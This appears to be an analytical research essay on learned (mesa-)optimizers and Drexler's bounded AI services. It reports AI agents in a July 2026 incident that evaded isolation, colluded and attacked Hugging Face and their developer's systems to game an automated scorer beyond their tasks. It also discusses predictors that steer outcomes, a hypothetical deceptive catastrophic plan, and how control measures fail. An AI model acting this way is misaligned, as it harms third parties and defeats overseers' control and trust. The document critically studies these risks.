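Training can select for steering if it compares models by their results after deployment. If a company runs both coin models for a month and keeps the one with the smaller error, it will keep the one that exaggerates. Reinforcement learning has the same effect if it rewards forecasts that turn out to be accurate. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it weren't there, and warns that changing the learning algorithm or training regime can reveal it. A developer could therefore introduce steering by changing how models are compared,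 without changing the loss function.

Some developers may even want an in-context optimizer to become one with goals about the world. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes research on performative prediction as a search for algorithms that produce models that perform well on the data that results from deploying them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that a firm whose predictions have enough influence can steer people towards outcomes that are more profitable for the firm.

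Accuracy alone won't reveal whether a predictor is shaping the data it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that actively do this, yet whose predictions no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes.

Still, a model that steers is not necessarily a world-directed optimizer. In the coin example, steering requires only a weight of 0.333 instead of 0.25. The company did the optimizing through its comparison, and the model doesn't represent its own influence. That would probably change if people in each new place reacted differently to forecasts, because no fixed amount of exaggeration would work everywhere. A network that inferred the local reactions and adjusted its forecast to them would then have an advantage, for the same reason that training on many regression tasks favours a general procedure. This prediction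 is theoretical, and the coin example doesn't test it.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

A regression fitter searches over lines, while Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, searches over all computer programs. It starts by giving each n-bit program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and these starting weights are called the universal prior. It then discards every program whose output conflicts with the data so far and combines the remaining programs' predictions of what comes next, according to their weights. No real computer can carry out the method exactly, but it serves as a standard for ideal prediction.

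In *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents could take control of such a predictor from inside its hypotheses. Simple laws can produce complicated worlds, so some fairly short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent life may evolve in some of them. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere might use the universal prior to make important decisions, and that one of the programs it includes simulates their own universe. They could then write predictions into some easily located part of their universe. They would predict correctly for as long as necessary to keep their influence, and when a decision they cared about came up, they would give whichever prediction led to the outcome they wanted.

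The correct explanation of the data also has weight, so the argument depends on which program is shorter. A program that simulates our universe could need many extra bits to specify where in it the data come from, such as the position of one particular camera. The program that simulates the agents may not need to include these details, because the agents can concentrate on the data that matter most for decisions and work out the details themselves. If this makes their program 20 bits shorter, it gets about a million times the weight of the correct one. No data can distinguish the two programs until the agents deviate from correct predictions.

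Nobody can do this bit-counting reliably, and it is unclear whether agents in a simple universe could work out enough about ours. The strongest practical reply is that the universal prior ignores how long a program takes to run, and simulating the history of a civilization would take far more computation than any real predictor has. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a search for the shortest program might well find an optimizer, but were less sure that realistic training would. They also conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer.

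A search over linear weights avoids Christiano's problem. A line through the origin only multiplies its input by one number, so it is too simple to contain an agent. It also can't give good answers now and bad ones later, because the pair (1, 2) fixes the slope at 2, which determines the prediction for every other input. "Double the input for the first thousand questions, then answer 0" is a short program, but no line can represent it. With eight input variables, eight pairs are enough to fix all the weights if the pairs are noise-free and none is redundant.

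This protection is weaker when the fitter works with features that earlier layers compute, as in a MesaNet. A feature can result from a complicated calculation, in principle even a simulation of a person, and a linear fit could give it a large weight. But the fit can only choose among features that training has already built. Christiano's argument therefore applies more naturally to the training process, because gradient descent searches over the weights of entire networks. The Sokoban agent shows that this search can find planners, but not that it can find deceptive ones.

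Agents are a useful hypothesis for predicting text written by people, even without simulated universes. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgment, including motives. One commenter on their post noted that a network might model a person and use the result as information, or it might itself come to reason like a person, with human-like goals, because that is a good way to approximate what people write. The network would have goals of its own only in the second case. The commenter called the argument quite speculative.

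### Reusing the search

Hubinger and colleagues also gave a more general reason to expect trouble from modelling people. People optimize, so a system that predicts them has to reason about optimization, and it could probably use the same machinery to optimize for itself. For example, a network might predict which roads drivers will take by searching for the quickest route to each driver's destination. It could use the same search to plan a trip if it had a destination of its own.

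Rohin Shah questioned whether such a network would fit the definition of a mesa-optimizer. He described a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that uses its optimization machinery both to predict other agents and to plan for some inner objective. Training would then have produced something that decides how to use an optimizer, which seemed to him more like a policy with a subagent inside it. Evan Hubinger replied that training would have produced the whole system, including the choice of how to use the machinery, so the system could use what it had learned for prediction in planning, or the reverse. Shah said he had understood this, but that the original definition seemed to require the learned policy to be an optimizer, not just to contain one.

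The chess network supports Shah's distinction. It looks ahead and often finds the right move in its middle layers, but its final layers sometimes choose a different one, so we could not predict its behaviour by studying only the look-ahead. Similarly, the route-finding search would be harmless in a network that only fills in other people's destinations. The network's behaviour depends on what supplies the destination, and a small change there could turn a predictor into a planner. Hubinger's reply is therefore more important for safety, even if Shah was right about the definition.

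Another commenter doubted that machinery for reasoning about a process can generally carry out that process. Someone who can reason about photosynthesis can't photosynthesize, and reasoning abstractly about arithmetic may use different machinery from adding two numbers. Optimization could be an exception, because a model can predict what a planner will do by solving the planner's problem. But the model could instead learn rules of thumb, such as that most drivers take the motorway, and then it would have no search procedure to reuse.

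One commenter claimed that rules of thumb could reach any level of performance with a large enough network. Another answered with a game in which two players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string. After each turn, a program replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code with no visible pattern, and the first bit of the hash after ten turns decides the winner. Looking for patterns seems hopeless here, so a player has to work through the possible continuations. The first commenter accepted the example and limited the claim to realistic tasks, but admitted not knowing how to define those.

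A planner could reuse little of the regression fitter. If language models contain searches that predict people's plans, those are better candidates for reuse. Training may already favor this reuse, because developers commonly train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to make it good at tasks.

Researchers could test this on a small scale. They could train a transformer to predict the moves of planners with many different goals, then reward it for reaching a goal of its own and compare how much training it needs with how much a network starting from random weights needs. Faster learning would not be enough to prove that the transformer had reused the circuit that predicted the planners' moves, since it would also know the rules of the game. Researchers would have to edit that circuit and see whether the transformer's own plans also changed.

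## Does a bounded task keep a service's internal optimizer harmless?

Drexler thinks a bounded task keeps an internal optimizer harmless if the task ends soon, uses limited resources and penalizes side effects. A network that spends effort on anything else will then score worse, and training will tend to remove that effort. The argument doesn't depend on which algorithm the network runs, so it should also cover a service that contains a learned optimizer. It works well for a routine that fits lines but is much weaker for services that make plans. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents with narrowly defined tasks attacked another company's systems.

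### What strong optimization removes

Safety researchers often treat optimization power as a source of danger, because a stronger optimizer finds more ways to reach its objective. In section 8 of his report, Drexler replies that this worry applies to open-ended objectives with weak limits on resources, and that optimization can make a system safer when its task is bounded. A car optimized for racing, for example, can't carry a load of passengers. Likewise, he expects an efficient translation system to have no ability to plan a vehicle's route, because that ability would use resources without improving translation. In section 11.6, he applies the argument to services that build other services, and writes that their components will have no spare time to think about world domination.

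We can write this pressure as a formula. Suppose that developers train a service to maximize

score = task performance − λ·(resources used) − μ·(harm from side effects),

where λ and μ are the prices of resources and harm. Leaving side effects out for the moment, a part of the network that uses r units of resources is worth keeping only if it improves performance by more than λr. With λ = 0.01, a route planner that takes up 100 units costs one point, so a translator does better without it. Knowledge of chemistry that takes up the same 100 units should stay if it improves the translations by more than one point.

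This pressure removes only activity that doesn't improve the score enough to justify the resources it uses. In section 9.4, Drexler allows that a service might perform tasks its developers don't know about, but not ones that both use substantial resources and are irrelevant to the objectives they set. Off-task activity that uses few resources can therefore survive, and so can resource-intensive activity that raises the score in a way nobody intended. In a small example, the Sokoban agent used extra steps to walk in circles, which gave it more time to compute.

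The service's objective needs a separate penalty for side effects. Suppose that a service plans one day's rounds for a delivery company. Under plan A, the drivers deliver 100 parcels. Under plan B, they deliver 103, because they park in an ambulance bay. If μ is zero, the service chooses B, because blocking ambulances doesn't affect the score. If each parcel earns one point and the company deducts five points for using the bay, A scores 100 and B scores 98, so the service chooses A.

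Drexler draws the same distinction. A bounded objective keeps the service from aiming at distant or long-term effects, but stronger optimization reduces unwanted effects only if the objective penalizes them. Someone also has to notice that the ambulance bay matters. Drexler suggests training models to predict what people approve of, using the enormous amount people have written about one another's actions. The service's safety would then depend partly on a second learned model, and a strong search for high-scoring plans would tend to find plans whose harm that model underestimates.

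### How short does a bounded task have to be?

In section 19, Drexler starts from the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a very intelligent system might have a terrible goal. Drexler points out that it also allows a very intelligent system to have a short-term goal, such as one that ends within hours.

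Instrumental subgoals can be useful even when a task has a narrow subject. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that someone whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could benefit from turning all available resources into chess-playing machinery. The argument that a bounded task keeps an optimizer harmless therefore relies on limits on time and resources, and how tight these need to be depends on how quickly a subgoal helps with the task.

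Suppose that a service completes r jobs an hour and has T hours. It could first spend s hours obtaining more computers, which would multiply its speed by k. It completes more jobs this way if

k·r·(T − s) > r·T, or equivalently T > s·k/(k − 1).

If a service must stop work for two hours to obtain computers that double its speed, doing so increases its output on any job longer than four hours. In an eight-hour job, it would complete 12r units of work instead of 8r, where r is its original hourly rate. The service therefore has a use for the extra computers in an eight-hour job but not in a one-hour job, though both are bounded. If a more capable service could obtain the computers in half an hour, the threshold would fall to one hour, so a time limit that is safe for today's system may be too loose for its successor.

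Rohin Shah wrote in his summary of Drexler's report that a bounded service will not have the usual instrumental subgoals unless they help with the task before it reaches the bound. A price on computers can remove the service's incentive to acquire them if the service pays that price, but computers it takes without permission might not appear in the accounts.

Drexler expects these subgoals to reappear in a world of services as "tropisms", tendencies of the whole system that resemble a plant's growth towards light. Users keep software that is useful to them, competitive services earn resources, and competition drives improvements in hardware. The system therefore tends towards survival and growth even if no part of it plans for either. He compares it to an economy and warns against treating such tendencies as the will of a single agent.

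That warning is reasonable, but it leaves the safety case incomplete, because limiting each service does not limit the collection as a whole. Drexler accepts in section 11.7 that some combinations of stable, task-focused components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways. He thinks developers could learn to recognize and avoid such combinations more easily than they could control a single agent that rewrites itself.

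### Broad knowledge with a narrow output

A service can learn a great deal about the world and still be able to do little in it. Drexler's example in section 21 is machine translation. Google had trained a translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and with little modification the same design learned to translate between 12 pairs of languages using 278 million weights. Inside the network, sentences with the same meaning had similar representations whatever language they came from. The system had apparently learned something about meaning, but it used this only to translate. Drexler describes it as a function that takes in one string of text and returns another.

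Translation stays narrow because of how developers score it. They can compare the output with a human translation of the same sentence, and nothing a reader does afterwards changes the score. The form of the output doesn't explain the narrowness, because a service that takes in a request and returns a plan for ruining a competitor also turns one string of text into another.

The chatbot XiaoIce, an example in Drexler's report, was trained partly to make conversations last longer. Like a translation system, it takes in text and returns text, but its score depends on what a person does next, so training favours replies that influence people. Drexler says systems that engage directly with people pose special risks, and he leaves open how many tasks naturally resemble translation.

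His prediction about specialization has fared worse. General language models now translate, write programs and plan journeys with a single set of weights, because much of what a network learns from one kind of text helps with other kinds. In his 2019 summary, Shah already doubted that separate specialized systems would win, because he thought deep learning had shown that one system trained end to end usually beats one built from parts. Developers can still give a general model a narrow job, but abilities the job does not need remain in the weights.

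### How much the regression fitter can support

A regression fitter is a good example of what Drexler has in mind, because more optimization narrows what it can do. For the prompt with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the loss for a slope w is 1.25(w − 2)². Every slope between 1.8 and 2.2 has a loss below 0.05. Requiring a loss below 0.0005 leaves only slopes between 1.98 and 2.02, and a perfect optimizer can only answer 2.

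Off-task activity would not reduce the error on pairs already in the prompt. MesaNets also give a little support to the point about broad knowledge, because they learned from ordinary text and the solver in each layer still only fits the context and stops.

This refutes the claim that every capable optimizer inside a network is dangerous, but it does not show that bounded tasks produce harmless optimizers. The fitter is harmless because it chooses only among lines, and no line can change the data it has to fit. A bounded task guarantees neither condition. The two forecasters for the flour shop had the same task and the same measure of error, but one caused a run on flour that emptied the shop. A one-week deadline would not have prevented this, because the run took less than a week.

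The experiments also didn't test Drexler's proposed pressure. The small transformers saw only synthetic numbers, so they couldn't learn about people, computers or companies and had nothing from which to form off-task plans. We therefore can't tell whether training would have removed such plans. A better test would start with a network that can already plan more widely, train it on a bounded fitting task with a penalty for computation, and check whether the planning machinery disappears or remains but stops affecting the output. The chess network suggests that this difference could matter, because a small edit restored sacrifices that its final layers had suppressed.

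The linear example therefore applies best to services that estimate, classify or translate, where developers can score each output against a fixed answer. We can learn little from it about services whose output is valuable because of what happens when someone acts on it.

### A plan to cure cancer

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a case of the latter kind in the discussion of Shah's summary of Drexler's report. Suppose someone asks a bounded planning service for a plan to cure cancer. Dai asked why the bound would stop the service from returning a plan that causes human extinction and includes steps for deceiving anyone who might interfere. The service could produce such a plan on time and within its budget, and then stop.

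A person who read the plan would reject it, but Dai imagined a developer rushing to build a powerful agent, who removes the part of the service that makes plans suitable for human readers and has the service write plans for machines to carry out directly.

Shah accepted the point and said his earlier answer had been wrong. He now replied that the instrumental subgoals would be "one level up", in the plan instead of in the service that wrote it. He said this seemed like a different and easier problem, though he admitted he couldn't really say why. One possible reason he gave was that the problem arises only if someone tells the service to maximize an outcome, and people could instead ask for a plan that interprets their request pragmatically. Another was that a plan is easier to point to and interpret than a goal inside a network, so people should find it easier to spot and fix its flaws.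 He conceded that people might not bother to check, but thought checking could become standard practice if it was easy enough.

Shah's distinction has some practical value, because a service that has written its plan and stopped will not defend the plan against criticism, and developers can ask other people or services to look for flaws in it. However, a plan with thousands of steps in a format for machines could be about as hard to understand as a neural network. Carrying out the plan can also take years and require more resources along the way, which the bound on the service was supposed to prevent. I find it hard to dispute Dai's further point that if designers made the planning services corrigible, meaning open to human correction, that would matter much more than the fact that they are services.

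In section 25 of his report, Drexler considers the related danger that a service that gives advice might manipulate its clients. Let p be the probability that a client follows the advice, and v the value of the result if the client does. For simplicity, advice that the client ignores is worth nothing.

| Advice | Value if followed (v) | Chance of acceptance (p) | Expected result (p·v) |
|---|---|---|---|
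| Better plan, described candidly | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Worse plan, described misleadingly | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |

A service that optimizes the expected result will mislead the client. Drexler proposes optimizing only v, the value if the client accepts, so that the service has no reason to make its advice more persuasive than it deserves to be. This solves the problem of manipulation but doesn't answer Dai's objection. If v measures only the number of people with cancer, the catastrophic plan can have the best possible v. Drexler acknowledges this limit, saying that avoiding such options depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment. He also expects competition to favour services with appealing advice over those with good advice.

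For engineering design, he recommends splitting the work among components. Some turn a client's wishes into a specification, while others propose, simulate and score designs. No component has the task of improving itself or optimizing the state of the world. Splitting the work gives people more intermediate results to inspect. But to score a design for a bridge or a medical programme, a component has to predict what the bridge or programme will do once it exists, so the service as a whole still selects designs by their predicted effects.

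Dai and Shah also discussed whether general agents would be harder to build than a full range of services. Dai thought that someone could assemble an agent from services, including a strategic planner, as soon as those services existed. Shah said that Drexler's arguments for his position were not strong enough that everyone should accept it.

### The attack of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on a set of cybersecurity problems. Each problem gave an agent one program to break into and one weakness to use, and the instructions ruled out other approaches. As written, each task was bounded, with a clear target and a clear end.

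The fullest outside account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 of these then took part in a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

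The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues concluded that stealing the answers was not the main aim. Many of the agents were working on problems that nobody could solve in the required way, because the specified weakness did not allow a break-in, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. They soon had a general method for producing the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside the scope of their tasks.

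This reading of their motive rests on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, far more than the three investigators could read in six days. They relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. They studied what the attacking agents wrote and did, not the networks' activations, so the incident provides no direct evidence about whether the weights contain a search like the Sokoban agent's. In their written reasoning, though, the agents chose actions for their expected effect on a scorer, which is observable world-directed optimization, wherever the computation behind it takes place.

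### A bounded task given to a general agent

The formula for the score shows why the incident is a problem for Drexler's argument. If an agent can change how the scorer judges its work, tampering with the scorer raises the score. The developers would consider this off-task, but because it raises the score being optimized, pressure to cut wasted effort would not remove it, and stronger pressure to score well would encourage it. A commenter on an essay by one of the investigators similarly suggested that perhaps the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do so.

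That essay, Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, also shows that time limits on individual agents did little to limit their combined effort. The agents' projects continued after individual agents had stopped, because the others could use what those agents had found out. Drexler's account of system-level tendencies leaves this possibility open.

However, these agents were very different from the specialized services described in the 2019 report. About 95% were copies of a single internal research model, and all or nearly all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. OpenAI says that the internal model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the company had trained the internal model for abilities including persistence and collaboration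 among agents, and only a few of its staff used it.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. In terms of the formula, some harmful side effects carried no penalty and helped to earn a reward. Drexler doesn't claim that systems are safe under those conditions. In section 18.9, he warns that a system with unrestricted internet access, trained by reinforcement learning to move money into certain accounts, might manipulate the news or crash a power grid.

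Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't look like the pursuit of a bounded task. Cotra reports that agents often helped their "peers" even when this did nothing for their own tasks, and some risked failing so that the group could learn something. An optimizer that pursued only its own score would not do this. Wijk and colleagues heard from a researcher that training to collaborate could explain the agents' readiness to take on work from one another, but did not investigate this. If that explanation is right, the incident is partly a case of general habits carrying over into a narrow job, which Drexler hoped specialization would prevent.

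In section 20, Drexler argues that developers can easily disrupt collusion between AI systems by using many systems with different abilities, histories and information, which make single decisions and can't see most of what the others do. The July agents were numerous, but nearly all were copies of one model, worked on similar problems for days, and could read one another's messages. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), David Rein of METR, who did not work on the investigation, describes the result as "a complex mini-society of AIs". Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion were mostly absent, so the incident doesn't refute his argument, but it shows that using many agents offers little protection by itself.

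A specialized service might have done less damage, because a network that could only analyse programs would have struggled to organize hundreds of others. But specialization only removes abilities that a task doesn't need, without making the rest safe. The task here was breaking into computer systems, so pressure towards specialization would have kept that skill and sharpened it.

Drexler's conditional claim is consistent with the incident. A service with a short task, meaningful penalties for resource use and side effects, and no influence over its own score would have had much less reason to attack anyone. But the incident counts against his further claim that these are "natural conditions for AI services". OpenAI had its own reasons for training a persistent, collaborative general model, and it then gave copies of it narrow tasks. It put the bounds in the instructions, but its training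 had sometimes rewarded agents for going beyond them.

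## Can developers avoid learned optimizers by keeping services narrow and weights frozen?

Keeping services narrow and weights frozen only partly prevents learned optimizers. A service that handles a single subject may still face a new rule in every job, which makes training more likely to produce a learned optimizer. Freezing the weights stops learning through weight updates, but the network can still learn from its prompt. Both measures work better if developers also control what enters the prompt and what the system can store after a job ends.

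### Narrow subjects with many problems

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training each network on a narrower range of tasks might make mesa-optimizers less likely, because each network would need fewer distinct solutions. They thought that using many separate services, as in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), might achieve this and still compete with other approaches.

Two services could both deal only with thermometers. One converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Its input changes, but it always multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32, so training can store the rule. The other corrects cheap sensors. Customers send a few raw readings with the true temperatures and ask for the true temperature at a new reading. If a sensor shows 10 when the true temperature is 12, and 20 when it is 22, then a reading of 30 means 32. If another sensor shows 10 at 11 and 20 at 22, a reading of 30 means 33.

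If there are only three types of sensor, the network can store a correction for each. If there are tens of thousands of types, it will probably do better by fitting a line to each customer's readings. The regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues suggest that training would find such a general method.

Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, is a clearer warning because networks trained on many different levels developed a learned optimizer that makes plans. This happened even though a service that plays one puzzle is about as narrow as a service can be.

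To make a learned optimizer less likely, developers would have to limit how many distinct solutions the network needs. They could accept only three approved sensors, or have ordinary software calculate each sensor's slope and offset and pass these to the network, leaving it nothing to infer. In Gibson and colleagues' experiment on Markov chains, giving the network each chain's identity had a similar effect, although the general method it discouraged was counting, not search.

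A network this narrow, with only three stored corrections, will give wrong answers for a fourth type of sensor. One reader of the 2019 paper asked whether preventing mesa-optimizers would leave systems unable to solve problems that didn't appear in training. One of the paper's authors replied that this was an open question, but that mesa-optimization was probably inevitable in a safe general AI that could compete with less safe ones.

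Accepting this drawback would not make the sensor service safer, because a routine that fits lines to readings is harmless. Preventing search in a planning service could make it safer, but people want planning services largely for situations that nobody has worked out in advance, where search helps most.

### Learning with frozen weights

In section 2 of his report, Drexler argues that discussions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. We call children intelligent because they learn quickly, and experts intelligent because they can solve hard problems. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems brilliantly. He made the same point in a 2018 talk, noting that machine learning already separates learning from the use of the finished software.

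He thinks this matters for control. A system that had to keep learning to work would also keep changing, so developers who tested it on Monday might know little about its behaviour on Friday. A released version with fixed weights avoids this problem.

However, a person with this kind of amnesia can still read a patient's notes and work out something new from them, even if it is forgotten by the next day. A frozen language model is in a similar position. We can write its output as

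output = F(θ, c, q),

where θ stands for the weights, q is the question, and c is everything that comes before the question in the prompt. Freezing the model fixes θ but not c, so the same model can triple a number after one set of examples and double it after another.

Fixed weights still help, because the network's procedure for learning from its prompt stays the same and developers can rerun a prompt to investigate a strange answer. But they can test only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens.

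Rohin Shah raised a related objection in his 2019 summary of Drexler's report. Once a reinforcement learning agent is trained, developers can run it without the algorithm that adjusted its weights, so its learned behaviour stays the same. Shah thought this did not address the usual worry about agents that learn or plan while in use. An agent could do this if training had taught it how to learn, if training continued after release, or if it had an external memory and could run its own planning process. GPT-3 later learned tasks from its prompt with frozen weights, and the Sokoban networks planned with frozen weights. After further discussion with Drexler, Shah wrote that he would still worry about inner optimizers and didn't know what Drexler thought about them.

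### Clearing the memory between jobs

Drexler could reply that developers can clear the prompt. In section 9.4, he points out that digital systems have distinct physical memory, so developers can cleanly separate performing a task from accumulating learning across tasks. He also lists restarting from a saved state as a way to control what a system retains. If developers clear the prompt after each job, the network starts the next one without what it learned from that prompt.

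In the earlier example of two slot machines, an agent with ten plays should try the uncertain machine, B, first. If it forgets everything after each play, it should always choose A, because A pays out on 60% of plays and an untested B has only a 50% chance. Clearing its memory removes a small instrumental subgoal, testing B, but also reduces its expected total by about 0.9 payouts.

| Agent trained for | Memory cleared in use | Choice on the first play | Expected payouts in ten plays |
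|---|---|---|---|
| Ten plays with memory | After ten plays | B | 6.9 |
| Single plays | After every play | A | 6.0 |
| Ten plays with memory | After every play | B | 5.0 |

In the last row, an agent trained for ten plays has its memory cleared after every play. Its weights still make it try B on the first play, and every play is now the first, so it keeps seeking information that it will never use. To remove this subgoal, developers would have to train the agent with the same memory limits that it will have in deployment.

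Clearing the prompt between jobs also doesn't limit learning within a job. A translator can learn only from the letter it is translating, but an agent that works on a program for several days sees the results of its own actions and can adjust to them. It may also leave notes or altered files that a later session can read.

Hubinger and colleagues expected the ability to save and recall information to favour mesa-optimizers, because it gives a network more time to finish long computations. In 2019, they wrote that a network that could store information across episodes and use it for long-term learning was completely hypothetical. A language model that can write to a file and read it in its next session now does something close to this. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also shared what they found, so clearing one agent's prompt would not have erased what the group had learned.

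### Limits on what a service can know

In section 9.3, Drexler argues that developers can limit what a network knows even if they can't understand its algorithm. Information absent from its inputs "in both training and use" will be absent from its outputs. A network can infer some things it was never given, but it could not, for example, work out a Wikipedia article from language-free knowledge of physics.

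Developers can partly control what information a model is trained on. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to keep knowledge about biological threats out of language models. A list of blocked terms flagged suspicious documents, and a small language model then reviewed them. This review used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that restoring the missing knowledge through retraining is harder after such filtering than after attempts to erase it from a finished model.

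Accurate filtering is difficult, though. Developers have to label enormous amounts of text, and according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents discards good data. Some developers also filter for reasons largely unrelated to making a model narrow. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future work.

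A model can still get information from its prompt that developers filtered out of its training data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use the missing information when researchers put it in the prompt. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also mentions earlier work in which researchers filtered a model's training data to remove French, but the model could still produce basic French when suitably prompted. The filter may have missed some French, or the model may have learned some from the prompt. Either way, developers who relied on the filter would have underestimated what the model could do.

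Drexler also expects systems to reliably lack skills far from their tasks, such as theorem proving in a vision system. New data in the prompt does less to weaken this limit, because a network can learn from its prompt only what its learned routines can represent. A network that fits linear regressions can learn new slopes from number pairs, but it can't learn to translate from them. The limit is much looser for a general language model, which can follow written instructions for an unfamiliar task.

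Limits on computing resources are even more reliable. A prompt can't add layers to a network, and if separate software stops the service after an hour, new information in the prompt won't extend that time unless the service can act on the software.

To avoid correction, a world-directed optimizer would need information about its own situation, such as who operates it and how they judge its work. Developers could try to filter this information out of the training data. A model that translates letters would be unlikely to encounter it later, because most letters don't mention it, but an agent that operates software might find it in an error message or search for it, as the agents in the July attack apparently did to learn about their scorer.

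### Supplying the optimizer by hand

In section 9.5, Drexler proposes giving a network access to an external tool so that it doesn't develop the same ability internally. Suppose that training subtracts 0.01 points from a delivery service's score for each unit of resources it uses. An internal route planner that uses 100 units lowers the score by one point, while a call to an external planner that uses 5 units lowers it by 0.05. The internal planner is then worth keeping only if it improves the results by at least 0.95 points more than the external one. Developers can also record every call, so they know when the service is planning a route.

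Hubinger and colleagues similarly suggested writing the search by hand and letting the network learn only the objective. The more optimization the handwritten program does, the less benefit there is in the network learning its own. A reader asked how this would help, since the danger comes from a wrong objective. A co-author answered that the aim was to prevent a mesa-optimizer from forming, not to make its objective right.

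Another commenter pointed out that if the objective is a separate part of the system, programmers know where to find it, can train it directly towards the goal they want, and can restrict its form. With a fully learned optimizer, they would first have to work out which weights represent the objective. The commenter acknowledged that a separate learned objective could still be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations.

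Hand-built search does not always prevent a network from learning search. In Leela Chess Zero, it even encouraged look-ahead inside the neural network, because the network learned to predict the moves that the search selected. Leela is not a fair test of Drexler's proposal, though, because its network can't call the search during a forward pass and isn't rewarded for leaving its own layers unused. A better experiment would let a network call a search program, penalize the network for internal computation, and check whether look-ahead still develops.

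MesaNet's built-in solver is already a substitute for a learned optimizer that fits data in the prompt. It makes the fitting easier to locate and control, but it doesn't prevent the rest of the network from learning other kinds of search.

### Optimizers that build other services

In CAIS, some services build others, and Hubinger and colleagues identified two places in such a chain where a mesa-optimizer could arise. One is the final service, which performs a task for a user. Its base optimizer is then the service that trained it, or the whole chain above it. The other is a service in the middle, which is an optimizer by design because it searches for good versions of the service below it. If that service was itself trained, it may have learned a criterion that differs from the one its trainer used.

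Suppose a company uses a trainer to produce route planners for 200 cities, and a development service produced the trainer. The development service rewarded the trainer when its planners delivered many parcels in a one-week trial. The trainer might learn to favour planners that postpone vehicle maintenance, because the vans won't break down until after the trial. This fault could affect all 200 cities, whereas a fault that arose in one final planner would affect only one.

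Freezing the weights of every service doesn't prevent this. Drexler treats the ability to learn as one more capability and notes that a service can build a new system without modifying itself. The chain of services can therefore keep learning while each released service's weights stay fixed. He also argues that optimizing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. That limits the trainer's time and resources, but the trainer could stay well within those limits and still produce planners that neglect maintenance.

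The separate stages give people opportunities to intervene. Hubinger and colleagues note that people would take part at many layers of the chain, and the delivery company could test its planners for three months before releasing them. A single agent that modified itself might offer no such pause. However, people have to know which delayed effects to look for, and automated testing services may have learned their own criteria.

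Parts of such chains already exist. Drexler observed in 2023 that developers used language models to generate training data for other language models. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training with two "teacher" models, one trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and the other for safety. The developers merged the teachers' capabilities into a final model through distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's behaviour. If a teacher had an unintended objective, the final model could learn behaviour that served that objective without learning the objective itself.

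### One general model for many services

In 2023, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but language models had shown that a single general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services, though he didn't consider the point decisive. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected.

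He still saw services as a good description of how people used AI. Developers adapt a general model to a role through further training and prompts, and he argued that generality makes this specialization easier. He also thought that language models supported his distinction between learning and competence, because they learn a great deal from text without having to act. But this point concerns how they acquire their weights, not what they later learn from prompts. In the same review, he acknowledged that a prompt can lead a model to act as a system with bounded goals or to propose plans for conquering the world.

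The 2019 proposal to restrict tasks is also weaker for general models, because it concerned the tasks a system is trained on. Prompting a general model only to translate doesn't undo its training on other tasks. If that training produced a learned optimizer, the prompt might keep the optimizer from affecting the answers but can't remove it from the weights.

Developers who want a narrower network could train a small model on a general model's outputs for one job. In 2023, Drexler cited research in which much smaller models trained this way for particular tasks outperformed large ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* discusses another approach, which confines chosen knowledge to certain weights during training so that developers can remove it later. This approach suits a topic such as biological weapons better than planning, because people can label text about weapons, while the Sokoban networks learned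 to plan from rewards rather than from text that someone could have labelled.

The systems described in 2026 show no clear move towards separate narrow networks. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training a separate teacher model for safety, then merging its abilities with those of the other teacher. The agents in the July attack had narrow tasks but ran on general models.

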